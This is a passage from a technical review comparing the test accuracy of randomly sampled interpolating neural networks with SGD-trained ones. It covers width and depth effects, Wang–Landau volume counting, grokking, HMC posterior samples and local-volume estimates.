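Let *g*(*x*) be the score of one class minus the score of the other, so that the decision boundary is where *g* is zero. Peleg and Hein write the normalisation in the original paper as

$$
\gamma(x) = \frac{g(x)}{\prod_{l=1}^{L}\lVert W_l\rVert_F} ,
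$$

where ‖*W*ₗ‖_F is the Frobenius norm of layer *l*'s weights, the square root of the sum of their squares. Their own version is

$$
\tilde\rho(x) = \frac{g(x)}{\max_{z}\,\lVert\nabla g(z)\rVert} ,
$$

where *z* ranges over the training and test images and ∇*g*(*z*) is the gradient of *g* with respect to the image. In both cases they put the normalised value into the cross-entropy loss in place of *g*. Multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number changes neither value in a network without biases.

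The second version divides by the Lipschitz constant *L* of *g*, which is its steepest slope anywhere. Between an image *x* and the decision boundary, *g* changes by |*g*(*x*)|, so the distance between them, called the geometric margin, is at least |*g*(*x*)|/*L*. *L* is hard to compute exactly, so Peleg and Hein use the steepest slope at any of their images. The function may be steeper elsewhere, so the result is only an estimate of the lower bound.

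The product of Frobenius norms is also an upper bound on *L*, but it becomes looser as layers get wider. In a typical random network, doubling the number of inputs to a layer lowers the output by a factor of about √2 relative to the layer's Frobenius norm. Doubling the width of LeNet doubles the number of inputs to four of its five layers, so γ falls by a factor of about 4. The wider network then has a higher normalised loss even if its decision boundary is just as far from the images.

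An invented example shows how this can create a trend within bins. Suppose that random interpolators of any width fall into three equal groups, with accuracies of 90%, 83% and 76%, and that the more accurate groups have lower losses. Each group of narrow networks has its own bin. If the normalisation raises the losses of all wide networks by one bin, the 83% group of narrow networks shares a bin with the 90% group of wide ones. Within that bin, greater width appears to raise accuracy by seven percentage points, although average accuracy across all bins is 83% at both widths. If the normalisation lowers the losses of wide networks by one bin, greater width appears to reduce accuracy by the same amount.

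Peleg and Hein found that, in the same random LeNets, accuracy rose with width within a fixed bin of the original normalised loss, as Chiang and colleagues had reported, but fell within a fixed bin of the Lipschitz version. Some bins contained no networks at certain widths, which made the comparison harder still. Peleg and Hein therefore base their main conclusions on the average accuracy of all interpolators, which does not depend on the normalisation. This average also bears more directly on how a typical interpolator behaves.

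### Width helps SGD but not random sampling

Peleg and Hein varied the width of LeNet by shrinking all its layers, producing versions with between 269 and 43,746 weights for MNIST. In the main experiments, even the smallest version could fit any labelling of the training images. They also tested a fully connected network and a small residual network. For each training set size, they collected 100 interpolators with each method and repeated this for four different training sets.

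SGD networks improved with width for every architecture and dataset. Random interpolators had about the same accuracy at all widths, except for a slight improvement on CIFAR-10 when the smallest LeNets became wider. The pattern was the same with 128 zeros and sevens.

The probability that a random network fits the training data also stayed nearly constant as width increased. This is not independent evidence, because the fitting probabilities at successive training set sizes determine the average accuracy of random networks that fit.

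Both findings agree with the theory of wide networks, in which the prior over functions approaches a fixed limit as width grows, and with Teney and colleagues' finding that width does not affect the complexity of random networks. In the matrix problem of Alexander and colleagues, width made random interpolators much worse, but the test inputs were at right angles to all the training data, which is not true of images of digits.

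A theorem by Madhow and Wang covers the uniform prior used here. Suppose that a ReLU network of width *w* and depth *d* generates the labels, and that the student has width *W* and depth *D*. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, a random interpolator's error is then at most

$$
\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n} .
$$

The bound grows in proportion to the student's width, but the actual error does not have to. For a student with five layers of 120 units, fitted to 32 examples, *WD*/*n* alone is about 19, so the theorem gives no guarantee for networks of this size. The flat curves are consistent with the theorem but do not follow from it.

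The improvement with SGD therefore seems to come from the training method. As width increased, the geometric margins of SGD networks grew much larger, while those of random interpolators grew only slightly. When Peleg and Hein trained the narrowest networks with SGD on 400 images, the networks still fitted all their training data and did better on new images. Weights that generalise well therefore exist for narrow networks, but SGD does not find them with only a few dozen examples. Peleg and Hein leave open whether a different optimiser could find them. If one could, very wide networks would be less necessary.

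### Depth hurts random sampling

For the depth experiments, Peleg and Hein started with a LeNet that had two convolutional and three fully connected layers, at a third of its usual width. They repeatedly removed the largest layer until only one of each kind was left. For MNIST, this reduced the network from 4,753 weights to 198. They also made the fully connected and residual networks shallower.

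Deeper random interpolators had lower test accuracy in every case. SGD networks also got worse with depth on threes against fives and on CIFAR-10, but their accuracy stayed the same on zeros against sevens. The geometric margins shrank with depth for both methods.

Peleg and Hein attribute the harm to the architecture because both methods followed a similar trend. This is plausible, but the two trends could have different causes, since deeper networks can also be harder to train. Removing layers also changes the mix of convolutional and fully connected layers and the total number of weights, so the experiment does not isolate depth.

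Deeper random networks were also less likely to fit the training data. Peleg and Hein take this as a sign that deeper networks compute more complex functions, but the evidence from untrained networks suggests that a stronger tendency towards constant functions could also lower the fitting probability. Deep random ReLU networks tend to give different inputs the same label, and these training sets contained equal numbers of both classes. For two inputs at right angles to each other, one from each class, the infinite-width calculation gives a random network without biases a 20% chance of labelling both correctly if it has one hidden layer and an 8% chance if it has ten. Coin flips would succeed 25% of the time. A stronger tendency towards constant functions would not necessarily lower test accuracy, so the drop in accuracy still needs an explanation.

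The result also differs from the theorem for deep matrix products, but that theorem assumes the target has the structure that depth favours. The difference between two handwritten digits, or between a bird and a ship, may not have the kind of simplicity that a deep random LeNet favours.

Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 128 images of zeros and sevens. Depth again hurt random interpolators and made little difference to SGD, but this is an easy task and still a small training set. They do not claim that depth is harmful in general. They note that deeper networks trained on plenty of data can generalise very well, and they speculate that random interpolators would too. Guess and Check requires too much computation to test this. Pakman and colleagues used a different sampling method to reach 600 training images, and found that SGD's advantage over random sampling generally shrinks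 as the training set grows.

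## Density-of-states experiments with more training data

Guess and Check fails on larger training sets because it relies on random sampling to find an interpolator. Checking every weight setting is also infeasible. Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024), in *Density of states in neural networks*, give the example of a linear classifier with 100 weights, each +1 or −1, which has 2^100 possible settings. Checking one every nanosecond would take more than 10^13 years. They and several other groups instead use the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from physics that can compare the volumes of common and extremely rare sets of weight settings.

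### How the Wang–Landau method measures rare volumes

Take a network with binary weights, and let *g*(*A*, *Q*) again be the number of weight settings with training accuracy *A* and test accuracy *Q*. A random walk that flips a few weights at a time and accepts every change visits each combination of *A* and *Q* in proportion to *g*, so it practically never reaches an interpolator. If we knew *g*, we could correct for this by accepting a move from (*A*, *Q*) to (*A*′, *Q*′) with probability

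$$
\min\!\left(1,\; \frac{g(A,Q)}{g(A',Q')}\right).
$$

The walk would then accept every move to a rarer combination and reject most moves to a much more common one. In the long run, it would spend equal time in each combination.

The algorithm estimates *g* during the walk. It starts with *g* = 1 for every combination and a factor *f* = e, and repeats three steps:

1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and compute the new training and test accuracy.
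2. Accept or reject the change by the rule above, using the current estimates of *g*.
3. Multiply the estimate for the combination where the walk now stands by *f*, and add one to its visit count.

The third step pushes the walk away from combinations it has visited often. Once the visit counts are roughly equal (for example, when the least visited combination has at least 80% of the average), the algorithm resets them and replaces *f* with √*f*, so later visits change the estimates less. Pakman and colleagues stop when ln *f* is at most 2^(−17), which takes 17 rounds.

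This works for tiny volumes because the walk reaches them through many moderately unlikely steps instead of one event of minute probability. Suppose, for example, that each additional training example cuts the number of weight settings that fit to a tenth, so that settings that fit all 30 examples are 10^30 times rarer than settings that fit none. Without the acceptance rule, a step from 20 fitted examples to 21 would be a tenth as likely as a step from 21 back to 20. With accurate estimates of *g*, the walk accepts every step up and one in ten steps down, which makes the two equally likely. Multiplying the 30 estimated ratios between neighbouring levels gives the ratio between the number of settings that fit all 30 examples and the number that fit none.

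The method yields only ratios of volumes. Mele and colleagues, who study only training error, fix the absolute scale by covering every possible training error and requiring the counts to sum to the total number of settings. Ratios are enough to find the typical test accuracy among interpolators. The walk uses the test labels, so it can measure how networks generalise but is not a legitimate way to train one.

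Changing one weight at a time is too slow for larger networks with continuous weights. A variant, Wang–Landau molecular dynamics, treats the weights as positions of particles and moves them all at once. A force pushes them away from combinations with a large estimated volume, while friction and random kicks keep their average speed constant. The force depends on derivatives, but accuracy changes in jumps, so the researchers use a smoothed accuracy. Each test example counts as a fraction between 0 and 1 that depends on the correct class's score minus the highest score among the wrong classes.

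### Small networks in which typical solutions beat trained ones

Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, applied the original algorithm to the toy problem of distinguishing two interleaved spirals of points in the plane, with 20 noisy training points from each. The networks had three or four hidden layers of six or eight ReLU units.

Zhang's prior was uniform over a box in which each weight and bias lay between −2/√*W* and 2/√*W*, where *W* is the width. Each parameter had variance 4/(3*W*), compared with 2/*W* for Kaiming initialisation, so a volume in this box is close to a probability under an ordinary initialisation.

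For each setting, Zhang trained 100 networks with Adam, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. Their average test accuracy was between 71% and 78%, depending on network size and training time. Networks drawn at random from the box at the same training loss averaged between 83% and 87%. Among networks with no training errors, whatever their loss, typical test accuracy rose with depth and fell with width. Zhang calls the effect of width counter-intuitive and leaves its cause open.

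Zhang concludes that solutions with serious overfitting exist but have too little volume to be a probable result of training. The typical networks support the claim about volume, but the trained networks were about ten percentage points less accurate than the typical ones. If Adam had reached solutions in proportion to their volume, the two groups would have had the same accuracy.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to real data, again with weights confined to a box of this kind. Their paper, *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in April 2026. They define entropy as the logarithm of volume, and "high-entropy advantage" refers to the largest-volume networks generalising better than trained ones at the same training loss.

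| Task | Weights | Training examples | Weights per example | Largest-volume networks compared with SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two spirals | 116 in the smallest network | 40 | 3 | Much more accurate |
| House prices | 6,661 | 730 | 9 | Lower test loss |
| Handwritten digits | 362 | 250 | 1.4 | More accurate, mainly at low training loss |
| Photographs of deer and frogs | 43,604 | 2,500 | 17 | More accurate |
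| Electronic property of polymers | 38,501 | 449 | 86 | Slightly lower or similar test loss |

The digit network had five convolutional layers but only 362 weights for 250 images, so it was barely overparameterised. With ten possible labels per image, it may not have been able to fit arbitrary labels. If so, it had fewer ways to fit the training data and still generalise poorly than the networks in most of the other experiments. The photograph experiment is a better test because it used a ten-layer residual network with far more weights than images.

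In the polymer task, a language model pretrained on about five million chemical formulas converted each formula into 768 numbers. The experiment varied only the weights of the small network that processed those numbers, so the largest-volume solutions relied on features that gradient-based training had already produced.

The comparison with SGD was reasonably careful. Yang and colleagues tuned SGD's learning rate and batch size and averaged results over 40 to 200 runs on the main tasks. They chose SGD over Adam because earlier studies had found that SGD usually generalises better.

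On the digits, typical test accuracy stayed at chance until the training loss fell to about e^(−1), or 0.37. It then rose, levelling off once the loss was near e^(−4), or 0.02. A random network that fits moderately well is therefore much less accurate on test data than one that fits very closely, so it is important to compare networks at the same training loss.

#### The advantage shrinks with width

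Yang and colleagues varied the width on a regression version of the spiral task with 250 training points, using networks with two hidden layers of 30 to 1,000 units. The largest had over a million weights. They compared typical networks with ones trained by Adam, because SGD did much worse on this task. The typical networks' advantage over the Adam-trained ones shrank as width increased and was gone at 1,000 units. On house prices it was almost gone at 100 units, and the same trend appeared on the digits and polymers.

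At 1,000 units, typical networks did about as well as trained ones, so the loss of the advantage is not evidence that typical wide networks generalise badly. Trained networks may have caught up because narrow networks are hard to train well. In Peleg and Hein's image experiments, SGD improved with width while random interpolators stayed about the same.

Yang and colleagues suggest that SGD finds good solutions because they occupy a large volume. That is a plausible explanation of why SGD generalises at all. But they also found that, in narrow networks, SGD ends up in solutions that are worse than typical, which implies that it does not sample in proportion to volume there.

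### Arithmetic tasks and grokking

Gradient-based training falls furthest behind typical networks when it produces grokking. In grokking, a network fits its training data quickly, does badly on new data for a long time, and then suddenly generalises. In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to combine two whole numbers *x* and *y* by a fixed rule and give the remainder after division by 67. They trained it on half of the 4,489 possible pairs.

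With the rules *x* + *y* and *x*² + *y*, the largest-volume networks generalised at low training loss. They generalised far better than networks at the same loss during training with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights, although AdamW eventually reached solutions that generalised too. With the rule *x*³ + *xy*² + *y*, AdamW never reached such a solution, and the largest-volume networks didn't generalise either. Whether typical interpolators generalise therefore depends on the rule that generates the labels, even when the architecture and inputs stay the same.

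The researchers used a less natural region of weight space in this study. They set separate limits for each layer to cover the range that ordinary training reaches, so the prior depended partly on trained networks. When they instead fixed the overall length of the weight vector at 30, grokking largely disappeared, and the typical networks were only slightly better than those trained with AdamW. Width had no clear effect.

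### Binary networks with up to 600 images

Peleg and Hein found an advantage for SGD with a few dozen training images, while Yang and colleagues, who mostly used more data, found the opposite. Pakman and colleagues proposed that the amount of data explains the difference, and tested this by varying it within one experiment.

The networks classify MNIST digits or the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST into ten classes. All weights are +1 or −1, with equal probability under the prior. The base network has one convolutional layer and a hidden layer of 64 units, with 75,958 weights in total. The wider network has 128 hidden units and 151,862 weights. The deeper network has a second convolutional layer, which adds only 324 weights. The proof by Buzaglo and colleagues switches off surplus units by setting weights to zero, which these networks do not allow, so the theorem does not apply directly.

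To save computation, the researchers counted only networks with at most five training errors and a test accuracy within a window ten percentage points wide. They chose the window by trial and error so that it contained the peak of *g*. They divided it into overlapping ranges, each with its own random walk, and let neighbouring walks exchange weight settings. For the base network on 300 digits, one walk covered accuracies from 62.0% to 65.9% and the next from 64.0% to 67.9%. They then joined the estimates into a single curve by lining them up where the ranges overlap. The longest run took almost a billion steps per walk and 645 hours.

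For comparison, the researchers trained networks with BinaryConnect, which updates a real-valued copy of each weight but uses only its sign to compute the outputs. They ran it using Adam, with both full and small batches. Each cell below gives the test accuracy in per cent for the typical random interpolator, full-batch training and small-batch training (SGD), in that order.

| Network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
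|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 |
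| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time. The typical interpolator of 30 images does better than that, but is still right only about a third of the time or less. The typical interpolator of 600 images is right about 65% to 77% of the time. Both kinds of gradient training do better in every cell of the table.

#### Does the gap close?

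Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrinks as the training set grows. In all twelve comparisons, the gap in percentage points is smaller at 600 examples than at 30, but four of the gaps widen again between 300 and 600. For the deeper network on MNIST, for example, the gap between full-batch training and random sampling grows from 8.3 to 12.6 points.

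A shrinking gap in percentage points is weak evidence that random sampling is catching up, because such a gap tends to shrink whenever both methods improve. For example, if the two error rates fall from 60% and 30% to 20% and 10%, the gap shrinks from 30 points to 10, but one method still makes twice as many errors as the other. The gap between a single random interpolator and the average of many behaves the same way in the linear models discussed earlier.

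Dividing the error rate of the typical interpolator by that of the trained networks gives these ratios:

| Network | Full batch, 30 examples | Full batch, 600 examples | SGD, 30 examples | SGD, 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 1.73 | 2.17 | 1.62 | 1.37 |
| MNIST, deeper | 1.57 | 1.87 | 1.31 | 1.36 |
| MNIST, wider | 1.71 | 2.08 | 1.65 | 1.80 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 1.66 | 1.39 | 1.56 | 1.35 |
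| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 1.46 | 1.19 | 1.35 | 1.25 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 1.72 | 1.56 | 1.62 | 1.58 |

By this measure, full-batch training's lead grows on MNIST with all three networks, while its relative performance worsens on Fashion-MNIST with all three. The ratio against SGD falls in four of the six cases.

Some of these declines probably reflect weak training more than strong random sampling. On Fashion-MNIST, going from 300 to 600 images did not improve full-batch training of the base network and made the deeper one slightly worse, with a spread of four to five points between runs. On MNIST, the clearest fall in the SGD column is for the base network, where SGD averaged 81.7% with 600 images. Full-batch training reached 88.5% on the same task, so a gradient method could find much better solutions. Pakman and colleagues used one learning rate throughout and report no tuning, so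 better-tuned SGD might well keep its relative advantage.

Random interpolators generalise much better with more training data on both datasets, as the volume hypothesis predicts, and their results do not depend on how well SGD was tuned. There is much less support for the claim that their disadvantage relative to SGD disappears.

The curves of *g* also became more sharply peaked with more data, for every network and both datasets. Random interpolators therefore differ less in test accuracy as the training set grows, much as Theisen and colleagues found for linear classifiers. Even with 30 images, *g* fell off quickly on both sides of its peak, but the average accuracy of gradient training was 17 to 30 points above that peak. This is outside the window, so the experiment does not measure how rare interpolators with that accuracy are.

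#### Width and depth

Doubling the hidden layer raised the typical interpolator's accuracy by 1 to 2.5 percentage points in five of the six cases and made no real difference in the sixth, Fashion-MNIST with 300 images. Peleg and Hein had found almost no effect of width, and Zhang had found a harmful effect on the spirals. The disagreement between the two image studies may not be meaningful, because both found small effects and Pakman and colleagues do not report how much their random interpolators' accuracy varied across training sets.

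On both datasets, the second convolutional layer helped slightly with 30 images and hurt by about two points with 600. With 300, it helped on MNIST and hurt a little on Fashion-MNIST. Zhang's typical networks improved with depth, while Peleg and Hein's got worse. Peleg and Hein speculated that deep random interpolators would do well with plenty of data. These results don't support that yet, but 600 images is not plenty, and adding one small layer barely tests the effect of depth. Pakman and colleagues attribute the discrepancies to the particular networks and datasets.

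### Whether data size explains the disagreement

The amount of training data alone cannot explain why these experiments disagree. The spiral networks beat trained ones with only 40 training points, about as few as in Peleg and Hein's main experiments. In the digit tasks, which are easier to compare directly, Yang and colleagues' typical network beat tuned SGD at low training loss with 250 digits, while Pakman and colleagues' typical interpolators were 6 to 17 points behind gradient training with 300.

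One difference between the studies is network size, with 1.4 weights per image in the first and at least 250 in the second. Yang and colleagues found that the advantage of typical networks shrinks with width, which fits this pattern, but in their experiments it shrank to zero rather than becoming a large deficit.

The studies also differ in how well a network must fit the training data. Peleg and Hein, like Pakman and colleagues, accept every network that makes no training errors, however narrowly it gets the labels right. Yang and colleagues compare networks at equal training loss, and because they limit the size of the weights, a network can reach a very low loss only by separating the classes clearly. Typical accuracy on their digits rose as the loss fell, and Chiang and colleagues saw the same trend with normalised losses. SGD's advantage in the first two studies may therefore come partly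 from reaching lower losses than a typical network without training errors. Lower loss cannot explain all of it, because SGD was also more accurate at similar normalised losses in Peleg and Hein's experiment.

The studies also used different types of weights (continuous or binary) and different training methods. Nobody has yet varied the amount of data, the width and the loss threshold separately in one kind of network.

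## Evidence from trained networks: posterior samples and local volumes

The density-of-states experiments use at most a few thousand training images. For networks trained on tens of thousands of images or on text, nobody can count interpolators or find them by Guess and Check, so the evidence is indirect.

Researchers can calculate what random interpolators would do if the network were infinitely wide, and compare this with what SGD finds. They can also take a long random walk through the weights of a real network, which gives approximate posterior samples if the walk reaches every important region. A third method is to start from one trained network and measure how far its weights can move before its behaviour changes. This last method gives the prior probability of only one region, so it doesn't describe the whole conditioned prior.

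### How often SGD finds each function

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared the probability that SGD finds a given function with the probability that a random network that fits the training data exactly computes it. In their main task, networks trained on 10,000 images classified handwritten digits as even or odd. They identified each function by the labels it gives to 100 test images, so about 10^30 different functions could fit the training set.

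To estimate the probabilities for SGD, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units a million times, each time from new random weights. They stopped each run once the network made no training errors and counted how often each labelling of the test images came up.

They could not count draws from the conditioned prior in this way, so they replaced the network with the Gaussian process it approaches at infinite width. They conditioned the process on outputs close to +1 or −1 for the training images, drew a million samples, and used the sign of each output as the label.

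The two methods found largely the same functions. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples made up 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian-process draws. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of each sample, and their probabilities under the two methods typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The mean test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. The Gaussian-process figure supports the volume hypothesis directly because it measures the error of individual random draws, not of their averaged prediction. It is also far below the 13.4% limit that Valle Pérez and colleagues obtained for a convolutional network on the same digits.

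Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for clothing images, film reviews and radar data, and for several variants of SGD. On the digits, the agreement improved as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

Agreement on hundreds of functions is weaker evidence than agreement on hundreds of independent tests would be. Most mistakes fall on a few hard images, and mistakes on different images are roughly independent. The probability of a whole labelling is therefore close to a product of one probability per image, so two methods that misclassify each hard image at similar rates will give similar probabilities to nearly all the labellings.

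Agreement within a factor of ten also allows differences that matter in practice. With the Adam optimiser, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the mean error from 1.13% to 2.67%. Mingard and colleagues call such differences second-order and argue that they do not affect why networks generalise at all.

The match was much worse when they randomised 20% of the training labels. The mean error was then 5.8% for the Gaussian process and 13.4% for the trained networks. Functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the Gaussian-process draws but only 24.3% of the training runs. The researchers suggest that training follows prior probability only when a few functions are vastly more probable than the rest, and noisy labels make the probabilities more even.

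#### The objection to infinite width

The comparison uses trained networks of width 1,024 and an idealised network of infinite width. Valle Pérez and colleagues had checked the infinite-width approximation by counting, but only on sets of about ten images. In Hanin and Zlokapa's linear networks, the effective depth determines how much finite width matters, and here it would be about 20, which is not small. Their formula does not cover ReLU networks or this much data, but it gives a reason not to assume that the approximation holds.

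The two methods also used different criteria for fitting the data. SGD stopped once the network classified every training example correctly, whereas the Gaussian process had to produce outputs within a few hundredths of +1 or −1, which is closer to conditioning on low loss than on zero training error.

Making a network very wide may also make SGD behave more like random sampling. Mingard and colleagues cite a proof that gradient descent samples exactly from the posterior in linear regression with Gaussian initial weights. Every gradient is a combination of the training inputs, so gradient descent changes only the part of the weight vector that lies in their span, and moves it to the one value that fits the data. The perpendicular part keeps its random initial value. Conditioning the Gaussian prior on an exact fit gives the same distribution of weights, because the two parts are independent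 under the prior.

Very wide networks trained with small steps are almost linear in their weights, so something similar may happen in them. But a calculation for this idealised training missed functions that about a third of the actual SGD runs found, although its mean error was similar, at 1.69%. Neither the theory nor the experiment shows that SGD samples from the conditioned prior in narrower networks, and in Peleg and Hein's experiment with 16 digits it did not.

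### Posterior samples from an image network

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, avoided the infinite-width approximation by sampling the weights of a real 20-layer network. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape that is lowest where the posterior density is highest. Each round gives the particle a random push, follows its motion for many small steps, and then accepts or rejects the new position. The acceptance rule ensures that, in the long run, the positions are distributed according to the posterior.

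The posterior here is a softened version of the conditioned prior. It scales the prior density down as the total training loss rises, so a sample may still make some training errors. The prior was Gaussian with variance 1/5 for every weight, which is wider than a standard initialisation. Kaiming initialisation has that variance only for units with ten inputs and a smaller variance for units with more, and most units in an image network have far more than ten.

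Each sample took 70,248 small steps, each requiring a gradient over all 40,960 training images. This took about an hour on 512 specialised chips. The researchers collected 240 samples from each of three independent walks, after discarding the first 50. They tested the networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and on a version corrupted by noise, blur and similar changes.

| Prediction | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on corrupted images |
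|---|---|---|
| Average of HMC samples | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| Average of 50 SGD networks | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| One SGD network | 83.4% | 71.0% |

The six-point gap between HMC and a single SGD network is weak evidence about typical interpolators, because HMC averages over many networks. When both methods average over many networks, HMC leads by about one point on ordinary images and trails by six points on corrupted ones.

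Izmailov and colleagues tracked the performance of individual samples mainly to check whether the walks had converged. They also found test images for which some samples from a single walk gave the correct label a probability near 1 and others gave it a probability near 0. Individual samples therefore make mistakes that averaging can correct.

An older paper, *Bayesian Inference for Large Scale Image Classification* (2019), does compare single samples with ordinary training. It reports that one posterior sample for CIFAR-10 was clearly more accurate than a network trained by optimisation without batch normalisation. With batch normalisation, the optimised network was more accurate than even the averaged posterior prediction. The sampler computed its gradients from batches of 128 images, so its samples are less exact than those from HMC. The result suggests that single samples can generalise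 well on real images, but whether they beat trained networks depends on how well those networks are trained.

The HMC results depended little on weight scale. Izmailov and colleagues found that averaged predictions beat the single SGD network at every prior variance they tried, although very small variances hurt performance. They suggest that once the weights are large enough to make the network very confident, increasing them further hardly changes its predictions.

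#### Did the walks converge?

A random walk can miss regions that hold most of the posterior mass, and no test can rule this out. Izmailov and colleagues compared the variation between walks with the variation within each walk. The two were nearly the same for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 but very different for some of the weights, so the walks were sampling different parts of weight space despite similar predictions.

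*Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) re-examined the same walks on other images. The walks' predictions agreed on 90% of the CIFAR-10 test set but on fewer than 60% of images in some other datasets. On images with certain corruptions, the walks' accuracies differed by up to eight percentage points, far more than accuracy varied within a walk. The samples are therefore reasonable evidence about averaged predictions on ordinary test images, but weaker evidence about the whole posterior.

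### How surplus units reshape the conditioned prior

One might expect a network that has learned something to have weights that look different from random ones. Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, show that this becomes less true as a network gains surplus units. Their simplest example is a linear network with one input and *M* hidden units:

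$$
f(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_{1,m}\, w_{2,m}\, x .
$$

Suppose the weights have independent Gaussian priors with variance τ², and the data fix the slope, Σ *w*₁ₘ*w*₂ₘ, at β. In the conditioned prior, every weight has mean zero and a variance that differs from τ² by an amount of order 1/*M*². The two weights of each unit have covariance β/*M*.

With β = 1, τ² = 1 and 100 units, the correlation between the two weights of a unit is about 0.01, so a single unit looks almost the same as one in an untrained network. But the 100 covariances add up to 1, the slope that the data require.

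A larger ReLU network with one hidden layer can imitate a smaller one by replacing one unit with *k* scaled copies, each of which produces a share of the original unit's output. The researchers study the solutions with the smallest total squared weight and the region just around them. There, the shares are distributed as if one drew *k* Gaussian vectors, with one entry for each weight of a unit, and divided each vector's squared length by the total. With ten inputs and four copies, each share averages 25%, with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

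Surplus units therefore usually take part in the computation, unlike in the proof by Buzaglo and colleagues, which switches them off.

For deeper networks, Kobialka and colleagues use an approximation around one good solution. A network with *d* weights, one output and *n* training examples has at least *d* − *n* independent directions in which a small step leaves its training outputs essentially unchanged. For example, a network with 10,000 weights and 1,000 training examples has at least 9,000 such directions. The data do not constrain the weights in these directions, so the conditioned prior keeps the original prior's variance there.

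They tested these predictions on small datasets with up to ten million posterior samples from 10,000 separate walks. In networks with four hidden layers, weights in the middle layers had distributions close to the prior, while weights in the first and last layers often did not. Strong correlations between weights remained. In narrow networks, the walks stayed in separate regions, whereas in wider ones their samples merged into a smooth distribution. This merging makes sampling more reliable, but it doesn't show that the samples generalise better. On one regression task, a small and a large network performed similarly although their weight distributions looked quite different.

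### Measuring the volume around one network

The unconstrained directions also affect local volume, the prior probability of the region around a trained network in which its behaviour stays nearly the same. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) gives one reason to measure it. The probability that a posterior sample falls near a given minimum of the loss is proportional to the posterior mass around that minimum, so a sample is more likely to fall near a wide minimum than a narrow one of equal depth.

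Scherlis and Belrose define behaviour by the network's output probabilities. A network with changed weights belongs to the region if its outputs differ from the original network's by less than 0.01 on average, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence on a set of inputs. Every network on the straight line between the original and changed weights must also stay below this threshold, so the region is star-shaped.

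To measure it, they choose a random direction *u* from the trained weights and search for the distance *r*(*u*) at which the behaviour has changed too much. In *n* dimensions, the ordinary volume of the region is

$$
V = \frac{A_n}{n}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(u)^n\big],
$$

where *A*ₙ is the surface area of a sphere of radius one and the average is over all directions. For the probability under a Gaussian initialisation, they add up the prior density along each line instead.

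#### Why the simple estimate is too low

Averaging over directions gives the correct volume in principle, but with a realistic number of directions the estimate is far too small. With a million weights, a direction in which the distance is 1% longer contributes about 10^4,321 times as much to the average. A few extremely rare directions can therefore make up nearly the whole volume, and a random sample will miss them.

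An ellipsoid shows how large the error can be. Suppose it has 1,000 dimensions, with a radius of 1 along half of its axes and 10 along the other half. A random direction mixes all the axes, and the short ones limit the distance from the centre to the surface to about 1.4 in nearly every direction. A sphere with the same volume as the ellipsoid has a radius of √10, or about 3.2, so a volume estimate based on random directions is too small by a factor of about 10^352.

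Large overestimates are very unlikely. The estimator is never negative and its average equals the true volume, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds the true volume by a factor of 10^*m* with probability at most 10^(−*m*). Scherlis and Belrose therefore treat the result as a lower bound and prefer whichever version of the method gives the largest value.

They improve the bound by importance sampling, which means choosing promising directions more often and correcting for this afterwards. They multiply each random direction *u* by a matrix *P* with determinant one, which gives a vector *v*, measure the distance *r* along *v*, and replace *r*^*n* in the average by

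$$
\frac{r^n}{\lVert v\rVert^n} .
$$

The ideal *P* would stretch directions in proportion to the region's length along each axis. For the ellipsoid above, every direction would then give the exact volume.

For large networks, the method constructs *P* from the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimiser already stores for each weight. A weight with small gradients can probably change a lot without much effect, so the method searches further in that direction. This clearly raised the volume estimates, but nobody knows how close they are to the true volumes.

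#### Results for three networks

Scherlis and Belrose tested a digit classifier with 4,810 weights, an image network with 3.4 million weights trained on CIFAR-10, and the small language model Pythia 31M. For Pythia, they estimated the probability of drawing a network from the initialisation distribution that behaves like the trained one at about

$$
\frac{1}{10^{360{,}000{,}000}} ,
$$

or a factor of roughly 10^12 for each of its 31 million or so weights.

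Volume grew roughly as the threshold to the power *n*/2, so allowing ten times as much change in behaviour would multiply Pythia's volume by about 10^(15 million). Volumes of different networks are therefore comparable only at the same threshold.

Pythia's local volume fell quickly at the start of training and then continued to fall smoothly. The image network's volume also tended to fall. One would expect this if a network needs more precise weights as it learns more.

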